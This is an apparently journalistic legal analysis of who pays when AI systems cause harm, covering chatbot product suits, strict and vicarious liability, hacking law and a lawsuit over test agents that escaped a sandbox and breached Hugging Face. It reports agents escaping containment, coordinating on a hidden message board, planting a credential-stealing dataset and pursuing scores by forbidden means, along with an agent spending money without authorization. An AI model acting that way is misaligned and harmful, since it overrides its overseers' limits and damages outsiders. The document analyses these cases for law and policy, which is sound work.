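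Ramakrishnan discusses a 1991 proposal by William Powers, under which a manufacturer that violated its own specifications would face an inference, or even a presumption, of negligence. Powers had manufacturing defects in mind, such as a bottle that leaves the factory cracked. Ramakrishnan doubts that a badly behaved model is defective in that sense. He suggests that courts could instead count it as a malfunction when a model acts against its developer's specific intentions, and a published description of how the model should behave would be good evidence of those intentions.

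Industry custom is also evidence. Following it usually helps a defendant but doesn't guarantee a win. In 1932, Learned Hand, the judge who later devised the negligence formula, held the owners of two tugboats liable for losing their barges in a storm. Working radios would have warned the crews, though few tugs carried them at the time. Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. For the same reason, OpenAI's complaint that every major lab has identified this problem would not be enough to excuse it.

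Industry custom can also work against a lab that falls behind. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey warned in the RAND report that developers who do not use industry-leading safety practices may substantially increase their exposure to liability. They advised people who want safer AI to develop and publicize new procedures. If one lab publishes a cheap way to catch agents that leave their sandbox, a plaintiff can ask why another lab did not use it.

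This gives lawyers a reason to keep a lab's promises vague. A lab can easily break a commitment to monitor every test in real time, and a plaintiff can easily quote it. Both are harder if the lab says only that it aims to monitor high-risk tests appropriately. Some courts have been reluctant to hold companies to their internal rules because doing so can punish a company for aiming higher than the law requires.

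Nobody seems to have measured how much the labs respond to this. Staying silent helps a lab less than it might hope, because a court would still judge it by reasonable care and by what its competitors do. Some states also require a lab to have a framework, although the lab has a lot of freedom over the wording. The danger is probably greatest for precise operational promises, such as when staff must stop a test, which are also the promises that outsiders can check.

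### When the model counts as a product

Product liability applies to companies that sell or distribute defective products. In a design defect claim, the plaintiff argues that the product was dangerous as designed, either because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect or because its risks outweighed its benefits compared with a feasible alternative. In a failure-to-warn claim, the defect is a missing or inadequate warning. Ramakrishnan points out that the comparison of risks and benefits is very close to a negligence test, although lawyers often call product liability strict.

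Software fits awkwardly into product liability law, which developed around physical goods and generally leaves services to negligence law. The first major test for chatbots was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued the company behind the Character.AI app after her 14-year-old son, who had allegedly become obsessed with one of its chatbots, killed himself. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains that the company argued its app was software and not a tangible good. On May 21, 2025, a federal court in Florida rejected that argument and let most of the case proceed. It dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025).

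The ruling treated the app as a product only where the alleged defect lay in its design, not in the ideas or expression within it (Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?*). The court issued it at an early stage, when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Legal 500's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots As Products* (2026) notes that the ruling is not binding in New Jersey, where legislators are considering a bill that would treat chatbots as products.

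*Raine v. OpenAI* has not got as far. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in San Francisco in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who they allege received detailed suicide instructions from ChatGPT. Their *First Amended Complaint* includes claims for defective design and failure to warn, each brought in both strict liability and negligence, so that the negligence claims can continue if the court decides that ChatGPT is not a product. The Raines argue that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article on a University of Minnesota law journal's website.

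OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It argues that Adam broke the terms of service by asking about suicide and had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used the product (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). In February 2026, the court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, including *Raine*, so that one judge could manage them (The National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026)). Legal 500 reported on November 10 that the cases were still pending, so the court has not yet found that ChatGPT was defective or that OpenAI was negligent.

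AI companies continue to contest *Garcia*'s reasoning. Google argued in May 2026 that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suited to product liability (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026). In October, OpenAI told a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT cannot be a product, in response to suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University (Field, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, 2026). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in late November OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, 2026). The court is free to disagree with *Garcia*, even though that case was also in Florida.

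Free speech is another obstacle in the chatbot cases. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, from the free-speech group FIRE, compares them to a suit by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a book about edible mushrooms. A federal appeals court ruled for the publisher because it feared that liability would discourage people from sharing ideas. FIRE has the same worry about practical advice from AI models, but it accepts that the First Amendment may apply differently when an AI system takes actions. The mushroom ruling would do little to protect a lab whose agent broke into a server.

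Later rulings mostly support what Ramakrishnan and his coauthors wrote in 2024 about uncertainty. The court in *Garcia* treated a chatbot as a product, and a Missouri appeals court did the same for Lyft's ride-hailing app in 2025. A California judge had ruled in 2023 that social media platforms were not products, but let negligence claims against them continue. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that harmed young users. Plaintiffs can evidently win claims over harmful software design without settling whether software is a product.

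### Models that nobody has sold

Even if every state decided that AI models are products, this would not help Hugging Face much, because product liability requires a sale or other commercial distribution and OpenAI's agents were still being tested. In a similar example from Ramakrishnan, a developer keeps a model to itself but uses it as a sales agent on public message boards, where it encourages a man's delusions about his brother until he attacks the brother. Product liability does not apply because the developer has not sold or distributed the model, but negligence does. The same is true if a thief steals a badly guarded model and uses it to kill people.

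Courts have extended product liability before, for example to companies that lease goods, but those companies were still part of a commercial chain that supplied the goods to others. Ramakrishnan thinks extending it to a model that never leaves the company would be a more aggressive step. New Jersey's bill would not take that step, since it concerns injuries to a chatbot's users.

Product claims can still affect a lab's internal practices, because the prospect of a suit like *Raine* gives a company a reason to test a model thoroughly before selling it. It gives the company no reason to make the test itself safe for outsiders, and a lab might even run more aggressive tests to find defects before release. Any pressure on how labs contain their tests has to come from negligence or another source of law.

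### The European Union's rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must write it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it covers products that companies put on the market after that date. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness.

The directive also addresses the problem of evidence. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant documents. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product didn't meet mandatory safety requirements, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage, a rule much like the one Ramakrishnan proposes for American negligence law. When technical complexity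 makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may only need to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

A European company in Hugging Face's position would gain little from the EU's product liability directive. Only individuals can claim, and the directive covers death, injury, property damage and loss of data, excluding property and data used for work. A manufacturer is also not liable if it never put the product on the market or into service. European product liability law therefore has roughly the same limit as American law and does not cover a model that is still being tested internally.

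The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have come closer. It covered fault-based claims by businesses as well as consumers. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused what its AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so victims still have to rely on each country's own rules about fault. Even this law might not have required disclosure about a hacking test, since an unreleased research model would probably not have counted as a high-risk system.

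### Dividing the blame

In the July incident, OpenAI built the agents and set up and ran the test, so no other company on the defence side shared responsibility. Responsibility is less clear in other incidents. Meta says that Irregular, which conducts cybersecurity evaluations for it, misconfigured a test and mistakenly gave one of Meta's models internet access. A victim could sue both companies, and The Indian Express reports that defendants in such cases could bring claims against one another. One expert compared this to a store that is sued by a homeowner over a faulty product and then pursues the manufacturer.

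California law is fairly favorable to victims. When several defendants cause a loss, each is liable for all of the victim's economic damages, and they can divide the cost among themselves according to fault. A victim could therefore collect all of those damages from Meta even if Irregular could not pay its share. But the victim would first have to show that Meta itself was at fault, perhaps for failing to check the test setup. Companies are generally not liable for an independent contractor's negligence, although there are exceptions for unusually dangerous work. If courts did not apply those exceptions to AI testing, a lab could reduce its liability by hiring a contractor to run its riskiest evaluations.

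Users can also share the blame. OpenAI makes this argument in *Raine*, and in the Florida State University litigation it argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley (2026), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Blaming users does not work as a defense for an internal test, where the only users are the lab's own staff and contractors.

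In the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, has proposed a general method for assigning responsibility when an AI system causes harm. The Brighter Side's *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* summarizes it. Hilbert divides an AI system's life into five layers of human choices: the objective developers give it, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions, and the care people take once it is running. At each layer, a court would ask whose decision was involved, whether it caused foreseeable harm, and how to divide responsibility.

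For the Hugging Face attack, the method leads back to OpenAI at every layer, from the tasks it set to how its staff handled the early signs of trouble. A plaintiff could use the layers as a checklist to draw attention to training choices that a court might overlook if it considered only the sandbox, such as the run that rewarded agents for exploiting the systems around them. For Meta's incident, the method would separate Meta's decisions about the model from Irregular's decisions about the test.

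The framework does not determine how careful each of them should have been, which is the hardest part of a negligence case. Hilbert does address the lack of evidence by proposing a presumption that would require companies to show they took adequate care when foreseeable harm occurs. He also acknowledges that lawsuits can take years while AI systems operate at enormous scale. *Raine*, for example, was still pending more than 14 months after the family sued.

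## Making developers pay without proof of fault

A victim who cannot prove that a lab was careless might still win damages in two ways. A court could treat the lab's work like blasting, where a company must pay for the harm it causes however careful it was. Or the law could hold a lab liable for the actions of its AI agents, as it holds an employer liable for the actions of its staff. No American court appears to have taken either approach, and each would require judges or legislators to extend existing law.

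### Reservoirs and wild animals

Strict liability for dangerous activities goes back to the English case *Rylands v Fletcher*. John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir. They found old mine shafts under the site and failed to seal them properly, so when the reservoir filled, water burst through and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands had not been careless himself, but he had to pay. The judges held that a person who brings something onto his land that is likely to do damage if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril." The House of Lords upheld the decision in 1868 and confined the rule to "non-natural" uses of land, which English courts now take to mean extraordinary ones.

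An AI agent getting out of a sandbox is a fairly close parallel to the escape of water in *Rylands*. Meta blames an outside evaluator, Irregular, for letting a Meta model onto the internet, but under the *Rylands* rule a contractor's fault would be no excuse.

Courts treat wild animals in much the same way. Someone who keeps a tiger is strictly liable if it mauls a neighbor, however strong the cage was. Under the traditional rule for dogs, the owner is strictly liable only if he knew, or had reason to know, that his dog was unusually dangerous. That rule would do little to protect a frontier lab now, because after the disclosures of summer 2026 no frontier lab can easily claim ignorance of what hacking agents do when they get loose.

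Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a scheme that Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard based on medieval English animal law. The scheme sorts AI systems by how much risk they pose and by whether a person or organization can answer for them. It classes a city chatbot that gives shopkeepers bad legal advice as a Pomeranian. A system that helps decide which emergency patients to treat first is a pit bull, which needs closer regulation but still has an owner. A freely copied model that thousands of developers have modified is a fox. Wolves are systems that are both dangerous and beyond human control. OpenAI's agents fit awkwardly into this scheme, because in July they had an obvious owner that was not controlling them.

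### The American test

American courts take their test largely from the Restatement of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. The Restatement does not bind courts, but many follow it. In the current version, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it meets two conditions:

- it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care;
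- it is not in common use.

A risk can be highly significant because harm is likely, or because the harm, though unlikely, would be enormous. Many state courts still use an older six-factor version of the test, in which one factor is the activity's value to the community. That version gives judges more room to spare a technology they consider useful, as Ryan Calo predicts they will.

Within days of OpenAI's July announcement, Weil argued that frontier AI development belongs in this category, alongside blasting, crop dusting and keeping wild animals. He noted that, to prevent such an attack, OpenAI had written a specification that forbade this behavior, trained its models to follow it, and tested them in an isolated environment with very limited network access. None of this was obviously careless, but the agents still got out. In his view, the category exists for this kind of risk, which remains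 after a company has taken reasonable precautions.

Weil also thinks negligence law puts too heavy a burden on victims, who would have to prove what reasonable care consists of when even developers cannot verify whether a model is aligned (whether it has the goals they meant it to have). Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove this, and each developer would work out where it could reduce the risk most cheaply, which might be in training rather than in the sandbox. Weil would back strict liability with compulsory insurance and, for risks too large to insure, punitive damages.

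Weil wrote before the August reports, which complicate his argument. They showed that OpenAI staff had come across the agents' message board at least twice and that the tests had continued. That evidence helps a plaintiff who alleges negligence, but it weakens the claim that care could not have prevented the attack. In 1990, a federal appeals court in Chicago faced a similar problem after a railroad tank car leaked a toxic chemical. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the shipper strictly liable, because tank cars leak when somebody fails to maintain or inspect them, and negligence law can address such failures.

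OpenAI could make Posner's argument, but arguing that a careful lab can contain its agents would make a negligence claim harder to defend against, because its own agents escaped. A plaintiff can bring both negligence and strict liability claims, leaving OpenAI to choose which to resist harder. The strict liability test also concerns the activity in general, not one accident. Anthropic, Google and Meta have all disclosed break-ins by their models during tests, so either the risk persists despite reasonable care or several of the world's best-funded labs were careless in the same year.

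Hugging Face would have more trouble proving "physical harm," which covers injuries to people and damage to tangible property. A court would probably reject the claim unless it counted interference with the company's servers and data as property damage. The test suits the accident that Weil fears more, in which escaped agents attack critical infrastructure.

Strict liability also covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. In 1954, Washington's Supreme Court rejected a strict liability claim from a mink farmer whose animals killed their young after nearby blasting frightened them. Blasting is dangerous because it throws rock and sends out shock waves, not because it frightens animals. A break-in by an agent that was practicing break-ins easily meets this requirement.

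### Is AI already in common use?

Driving kills many people even though most drivers are careful, yet courts do not apply strict liability to it, because almost everyone drives. In 1907, a Georgia court rejected an argument that cars should be classed with ferocious animals, and said the real danger was the ferocity of their drivers. Hundreds of millions of people now use AI models, so a lab could argue that AI is now as ordinary as driving.

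The Restatement's commentary offers labs an even better comparison. It treats supplying a town's electricity as a common activity, even when only one company does it, because the wires reach most homes. A lab whose models are used daily in most offices could argue that its activity is common for the same reason.

Whether a court considers a developer's activity common depends largely on how it describes that activity. Courts have long treated blasting as uncommon because few people do it, even though nearly everyone benefits from tunnels and quarries. Similarly, only a handful of companies train frontier models. Very few can set tens of thousands of agents with weakened safeguards to work on breaking into software, as OpenAI did in July. If a court defines the activity that way, ChatGPT's popularity has little bearing on whether it is common.

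This narrower description seems better for internal tests. One justification for the common-use exception is that drivers impose similar risks on one another, so the risks roughly even out. Hugging Face did not impose a similar risk on OpenAI, because it was not running experimental hacking agents that might have broken into OpenAI.

But the argument may not hold for long. As capable models become cheaper, many more security firms will be able to test software with agents of this kind. Many states once made aircraft operators strictly liable for damage on the ground, but most dropped the rule as flying became safer and more common. Shavell argues that the exception is a mistake in any case, because a dangerous activity is no less dangerous when many people do it.

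### Treating the agent as an employee

Vicarious liability, also called *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), applies regardless of how dangerous or unusual the work is or how well the employer chose and trained its staff.

An employer's liability for its employees' torts does not extend to AI agents, for two reasons. An AI system cannot commit a tort because it owes nobody a legal duty, and it cannot be an employee because employment is a relationship between legal persons. The American Law Institute's 2006 Restatement of Agency concludes that a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense and is merely an instrument of the person who uses it. A court would therefore treat OpenAI's agents as tools and ask whether OpenAI had been careless with them.

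Weil considers what would happen if the law held AI systems to the same tort duties as people. An agent that broke into a server would then have committed a tort, and the company that gave it the task could be liable. The agent has no money, so its duty would matter only as a basis for the company's liability.

Employers are liable for only some of what their employees do, and Weil illustrates the limit with a nightclub bouncer. The club is liable if he is too rough at the door and breaks a customer's arm, but not if he leaves his post to assault a romantic rival. OpenAI's agents were more like the rough bouncer, because they used forbidden methods to pursue the high score OpenAI had told them to get. An employer usually cannot escape liability by showing that it prohibited the method. The later finding that the agents were mainly looking for clues about the scorer does not change this much,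 since they were still trying to get a good score.

The employment approach would cover some harms that the rule on dangerous activities would miss. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, mentions that OpenAI's experimental agent Operator reportedly spent a person's money without authorization. That isn't dangerous in the way blasting is, but an employer would normally be liable for an employee who did it on the job.

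This approach works less well when a model pursues a goal that nobody gave it. Suppose an agent accidentally picked up a goal during training and broke into a company to pursue it. Weil thinks the developer would probably not be liable, because the agent, like the jealous bouncer, would be acting for itself. This is a serious gap, since a model pursuing its own goals is among the things safety researchers fear most. It also gives the lab a strange incentive to argue in court that its model had stopped working for it, rather than that the model had followed instructions too eagerly.

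The July attack shows how hard it could be to tell these cases apart. OpenAI found that one of its training runs had rewarded agents for probing and exploiting the systems around them. Its lawyers could argue that the agents had developed a tendency to break into systems that had nothing to do with the test. A plaintiff would answer that OpenAI's training had produced that tendency.

Some courts already take a broader view of employer liability. In 1968, a federal appeals court made the US government pay after a drunken sailor, returning to his ship at night, opened the valves of the drydock that held it. The court regarded damage by sailors coming back from shore as a characteristic risk of running a ship, even though this sailor was not trying to serve the government. California courts similarly ask whether the employee's conduct was so unusual or startling that it would be unfair to make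 the employer pay for it. Developers have known for years that models can learn goals they did not intend, so a court taking this approach might well hold the lab liable.

Many lawyers dislike the idea of giving machines any legal status. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026), Jason Allen and Florian Gamper reject both legal personality for AI systems and the view that they are mere tools, and conclude that liability must ultimately fall on people or companies. A model product liability bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, states that an AI model is not a legal person and bars companies from defending themselves by saying that the model "acted on its own," a defense California has already abolished.

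Weil shares these critics' goal of stopping companies from using their models as scapegoats, since his approach would make the company pay for the agent's wrongs. A legislature could also make the company pay without deciding what kind of thing an AI system is. Weil says that bills in Rhode Island and New York start from the principle that someone should be liable when an AI system does something that would be a tort if a human did it. Under these bills, if neither the user nor any business that adapted the model intended the conduct or was negligent, the developer pays, however careful it was. Such a rule would also cover the agent with its own agenda, because liability would not depend on whose goal the agent was pursuing.

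### The CLAIM Act

In early October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of a similar measure, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Plaintiffs could seek damages (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). The draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

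The case for liability without proof of fault is strongest for third parties, meaning people and companies that have no contract with the developer, because they never agreed to the risk and could not negotiate over it. Hugging Face, for example, had no contract covering OpenAI's tests. Under such a rule, a developer could not defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care, but unless a statute provides otherwise, it could normally still deny that its system caused the harm or argue that the victim's carelessness contributed to it.

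Whether any such law applies before release matters most for a lab's internal practices. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would impose strict liability for catastrophes on those who "develop and release" the most powerful systems. A court might read those words to exclude a research model that is still being tested. According to The National Law Review, New Jersey's chatbot bill would also deny providers the defense of reasonable care, but only for injuries to users.

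Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill with a fault-based rule. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would make developers liable for hacking by their agents if the developers knew or should have known that the agents could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The bill would give Hugging Face a clearer claim, but the company would still have to argue about what was reasonable.

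Trahan's draft has better prospects than it did when she released it. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and are preparing AI bills that include company liability. President Trump would still have to sign any bill, unless Congress overrode his veto. His administration favors liability over new regulation but argues that existing liability laws are enough.

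### Objections

One objection to liability without fault is that courts can adapt negligence law to AI instead. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, said at a Washington panel in October that traditional legal frameworks were a reasonable place to start, according to Keith (2026) in *Panel*. He expected courts to examine the company's conduct: "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company." Martin Hilbert likewise thinks that a developer remains responsible for known kinds of failure even if it cannot predict every output, according to The Brighter Side.

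The panelists also warned that existing law has no straightforward answer when nobody intended what an agent did. Stanciuc reports that Weil told Bloomberg an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and still leave nobody liable. Both sides have a point. Courts applying negligence law learn from past incidents, so they will probably deal well with the next break-in that resembles July's. They will do worst with a new kind of accident, where no one has yet established what a careful lab would have done, and strict liability would add the most there.

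Liability without proof of fault could also hurt small companies and developers of open-weight models, who publish a model's parameters so that anyone can download and change it. Open-weight developers cannot monitor what people do with a published model or take it back. The principle behind the Rhode Island and New York bills offers them some protection. If someone removes a model's safeguards to attack a hospital, that person intended the harm, so the developer would be liable only if it was at fault. The Future of Life Institute would protect a developer only if someone had altered the model "substantially and unforeseeably." People often remove safeguards from open models, so a court could easily find that the developer should have foreseen the change.

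Supporters can limit the burden by covering only the largest developers or the worst harms, as the Future of Life Institute does in its strict liability bill. The group also argues that small firms are already badly off, because frontier labs use contracts to shift liability to businesses that cannot test or fix the underlying model. New Jersey's bill lacks such limits, and the National Law Review points out that it could reach any business that puts a customer service chatbot on its website. These concerns are weak arguments against strict liability for internal tests, because no outsider has modified the model at that stage and a small developer need not run tests on the scale of OpenAI's.

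Strict liability might also discourage useful tests. A lab that does not measure how well its models can hack may release a dangerous one without knowing it, and Weil himself accepts that OpenAI may have had good reason to weaken the safeguards for its test. New York's highest court had a similar fear in 1873, when it refused to follow *Rylands* after a steam boiler exploded, reasoning that "we must have factories, machinery, dams, canals and railroads."

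If the lab is also strictly liable for harm after release, skipping the test is a poor way to save money, because the lab will have to pay for harm from any problem the test would have caught. But a plaintiff's best way to argue that the activity is not in common use is to define it narrowly, as training and testing frontier agents. A court that accepted this might apply strict liability to tests and leave released models to negligence law. The lab would then have a reason to test less and release sooner. Legislators could avoid this by applying the same rule before and after release, which is harder for a court deciding one case at a time. They could also use alternatives to ordinary lawsuits. ARI compares tort liability with conditional immunity for developers and with no-fault compensation for victims.

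Finally, liability without proof of fault may not make a company more careful than negligence liability would. It would not do so for the containment upgrade in the earlier example, but it would make the company more careful about precautions that courts cannot easily observe or do not yet know to require, and about whether to run a risky test at all.

Strict liability could also change what outsiders learn about a lab. In a negligence case, the plaintiff needs internal messages and test records to prove carelessness, and some of them may become public at trial. Under strict liability, the plaintiff has less reason to ask for them, and the lab can pay without a court deciding whether its practices were adequate. But the lab also has less to fear from keeping honest records. A memo showing that staff ignored a warning could still expose the lab to punitive damages, but would no longer determine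 whether the lab had to compensate the victim.

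## Hacking laws and the problem of intent

If a person had done to Hugging Face what OpenAI's agents did, prosecutors could have charged them under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. Its best-known offense is intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information from it. The maximum sentence for a first offense is one year in prison, or five years in more serious cases, such as hacking for profit.

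The law firm Dickinson Wright explains in *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) that victims can also sue under the Act if they lose at least $5,000. The cost of investigating a break-in and restoring systems counts toward that sum, so Hugging Face could avoid the argument over property damage that it would face in a negligence case. But it would have to prove that OpenAI got into its servers on purpose.

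### Whose intent counts

Nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted the agents to break into Hugging Face. The agents cannot commit a crime, because they are not legal persons. If an employee had told them to attack Hugging Face, the case would be simple, since a person who commits a crime with a tool is guilty of it. Prosecutors can also charge a company for crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit. But someone must normally have had a guilty state of mind.

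Criminal lawyers commonly distinguish four states of mind. OpenAI's key decision was probably to resume testing in early July, after agents had escaped once.

| State of mind | What a prosecutor would have to prove about someone at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Purpose | They wanted the agents to get into other organizations' computers |
| Knowledge | They were practically certain that the agents would |
| Recklessness | They knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the agents would, and disregarded it |
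| Negligence | They should have known of that risk |

Courts often treat practical certainty as a form of intent. A man who blows up a plane to collect insurance on its cargo intends to kill the passengers, even if he would be happy for them to survive. It is less clear that this would be enough under the CFAA. In 1986 Congress raised the requirement for this offense from "knowingly" to "intentionally," and a Senate committee explained that it did not want to punish people who got into a computer by mistake or through carelessness. A prosecutor would struggle to prove even practical certainty, because before the tests resumed, OpenAI's staff had closed the escape route they knew about.

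Recklessness would be easier to prove, but it is not enough under the CFAA, which punishes people who recklessly damage a computer only if they accessed it intentionally. Ryan Calo's view that a company would have to be at least reckless therefore describes only a minimum. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on September 30 that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit hacking laws in some cases, though he sees a role for criminal law, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

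Since 2001 the Act has also barred civil plaintiffs from suing under it over the negligent design of software. A victim who thinks a lab built or trained its agent carelessly has to use tort law instead.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity over Perplexity's AI shopping tools. It was the first federal appeals court to consider whether AI agents acting for users can legally access online platforms, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

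Perplexity's web browser, Comet, runs on the user's own computer and includes an AI agent that can log in to the user's Amazon account and shop. The agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site (National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* describes the technology in detail). Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products were not welcome, and Perplexity chose not to label the agent's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and California's equivalent. In March a judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agent off Amazon, but the order never took effect because Perplexity appealed.

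The Ninth Circuit threw out the order. Mondaq's *Who’s Really At The Keyboard?* (2026) quotes its reasoning that the CFAA "contemplates access by a person" and that the agent is "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes." The court concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, had used the tool to access Amazon's computers, because the customer's browser communicated directly with Amazon's servers and Perplexity's servers never did.

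The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favor. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* reports that they worried a broader reading could expose ordinary users to prosecution, and that they reached the same result under California's law. The court limited its decision to the evidence before it and left Amazon free to pursue other claims, such as breach of contract. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court let the ruling stand on September 10.

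OpenAI built the agents, gave them their task and ran them, so it could not argue that someone else was using the tool. The ruling therefore makes it somewhat easier to say that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's computers. It does not help to prove that the access was intentional. Comet's customers chose to visit Amazon and asked the agent to help, so their intent was never in doubt. In July, no customer chose Hugging Face, and no OpenAI employee seems to have chosen it either.

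OpenAI could also draw on the ruling. One of the judges, John Hinderaker, noted that Congress had not designed the 1986 Act for AI agents and warned that extending it could have unintended consequences. If access under the Act requires a person, and no person chose the target, a court might even decide that nobody "accessed" Hugging Face. That would be a strange result for an anti-hacking law, but judges sometimes prefer to let legislators fill gaps in criminal statutes.

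### LASST's claim under California law

On September 29, the New York nonprofit LASST and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed a lawsuit that avoids the federal Act. They sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court. According to Constantin, CNBC reported that the lawsuit appears to be the first public case that seeks to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue systems.

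LASST relies on section 502 of California's Penal Code, the state's computer crime law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI "knowingly and without permission" accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused them "to be accessed." It also alleges that OpenAI took or used data and introduced a "computer contaminant," the law's term for malicious code. The agents had uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers disclose login credentials.

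This California law fits the July attack better than the CFAA does, because it requires knowledge instead of intent and covers anyone who causes access as well as anyone who carries it out. The Ninth Circuit treated the two laws alike in the Perplexity case, but the state's courts can interpret the California law for themselves.

OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit." Dickinson Wright reported on November 9 that the company defends itself by citing the technical report it published, its decision to slow development, and a model it held back for not meeting safety standards. No court appears to have ruled on any part of the case since then.

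### Can a group that nobody hacked sue?

LASST cannot sue directly under section 502 because only the owner or lessee of a computer or data can do so. It therefore uses California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs ask a court to stop a business practice that breaks another law. Since 2004, such plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice. LASST claims staff time as its loss. It says its employees set aside "dozens of hours of work" on other projects to explain the attack to officials, advocacy groups and ordinary people, including at three briefings.

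This argument has some support in a 2023 decision by California's Supreme Court, which allowed the California Medical Association to sue Aetna, a health insurer, after the association's staff had spent at least 200 hours responding to an Aetna policy. The court accepted staff time as a loss if an organization spent it responding to a threat to its existing mission rather than on preparing the lawsuit.

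OpenAI will probably respond that LASST exists to deal with unsafe technology, so briefing people about the attack was its normal work. The medical association was also helping its own members, whom Aetna's policy affected directly, while LASST was mostly informing the public. LASST's argument would be weaker in federal court, where the US Supreme Court said in 2024 that an organization cannot gain the right to sue just by spending money. The State of California does not need to show any loss of its own, so its suit would continue even if a judge dismissed LASST's on this ground.

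### Does removing a defense prove knowledge?

If LASST can sue, it still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. Lotz reports that LASST makes this claim in two ways. In one version, the agents themselves "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face. In the other, employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness."

LASST cites the METR report for reasoning text in which some agents described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical," and an OpenAI blog post for an agent that called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking." If an employee had written this, a court would normally treat the employee's knowledge as the company's. But if an agent is only a tool, it has no knowledge in the legal sense, whatever appears in its reasoning text.

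To get around this, LASST cites section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, added by Assembly Bill 316. Under that section, a company that developed, modified or used the AI cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm." LASST reasons that OpenAI is responsible for what the agents did because it both developed and deployed them.

Section 1714.46 removes a defense, but LASST still has to prove knowledge, and OpenAI can deny that without mentioning the agents' autonomy. The company could accept that it caused the break-in and still argue that none of its staff knew until a week after it ended. The law seems more useful in a negligence case, where it stops a lab from arguing that its own agent was an outsider whose actions broke the chain of causation. The section also refers to harm "to the plaintiff," and the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, not LASST's.

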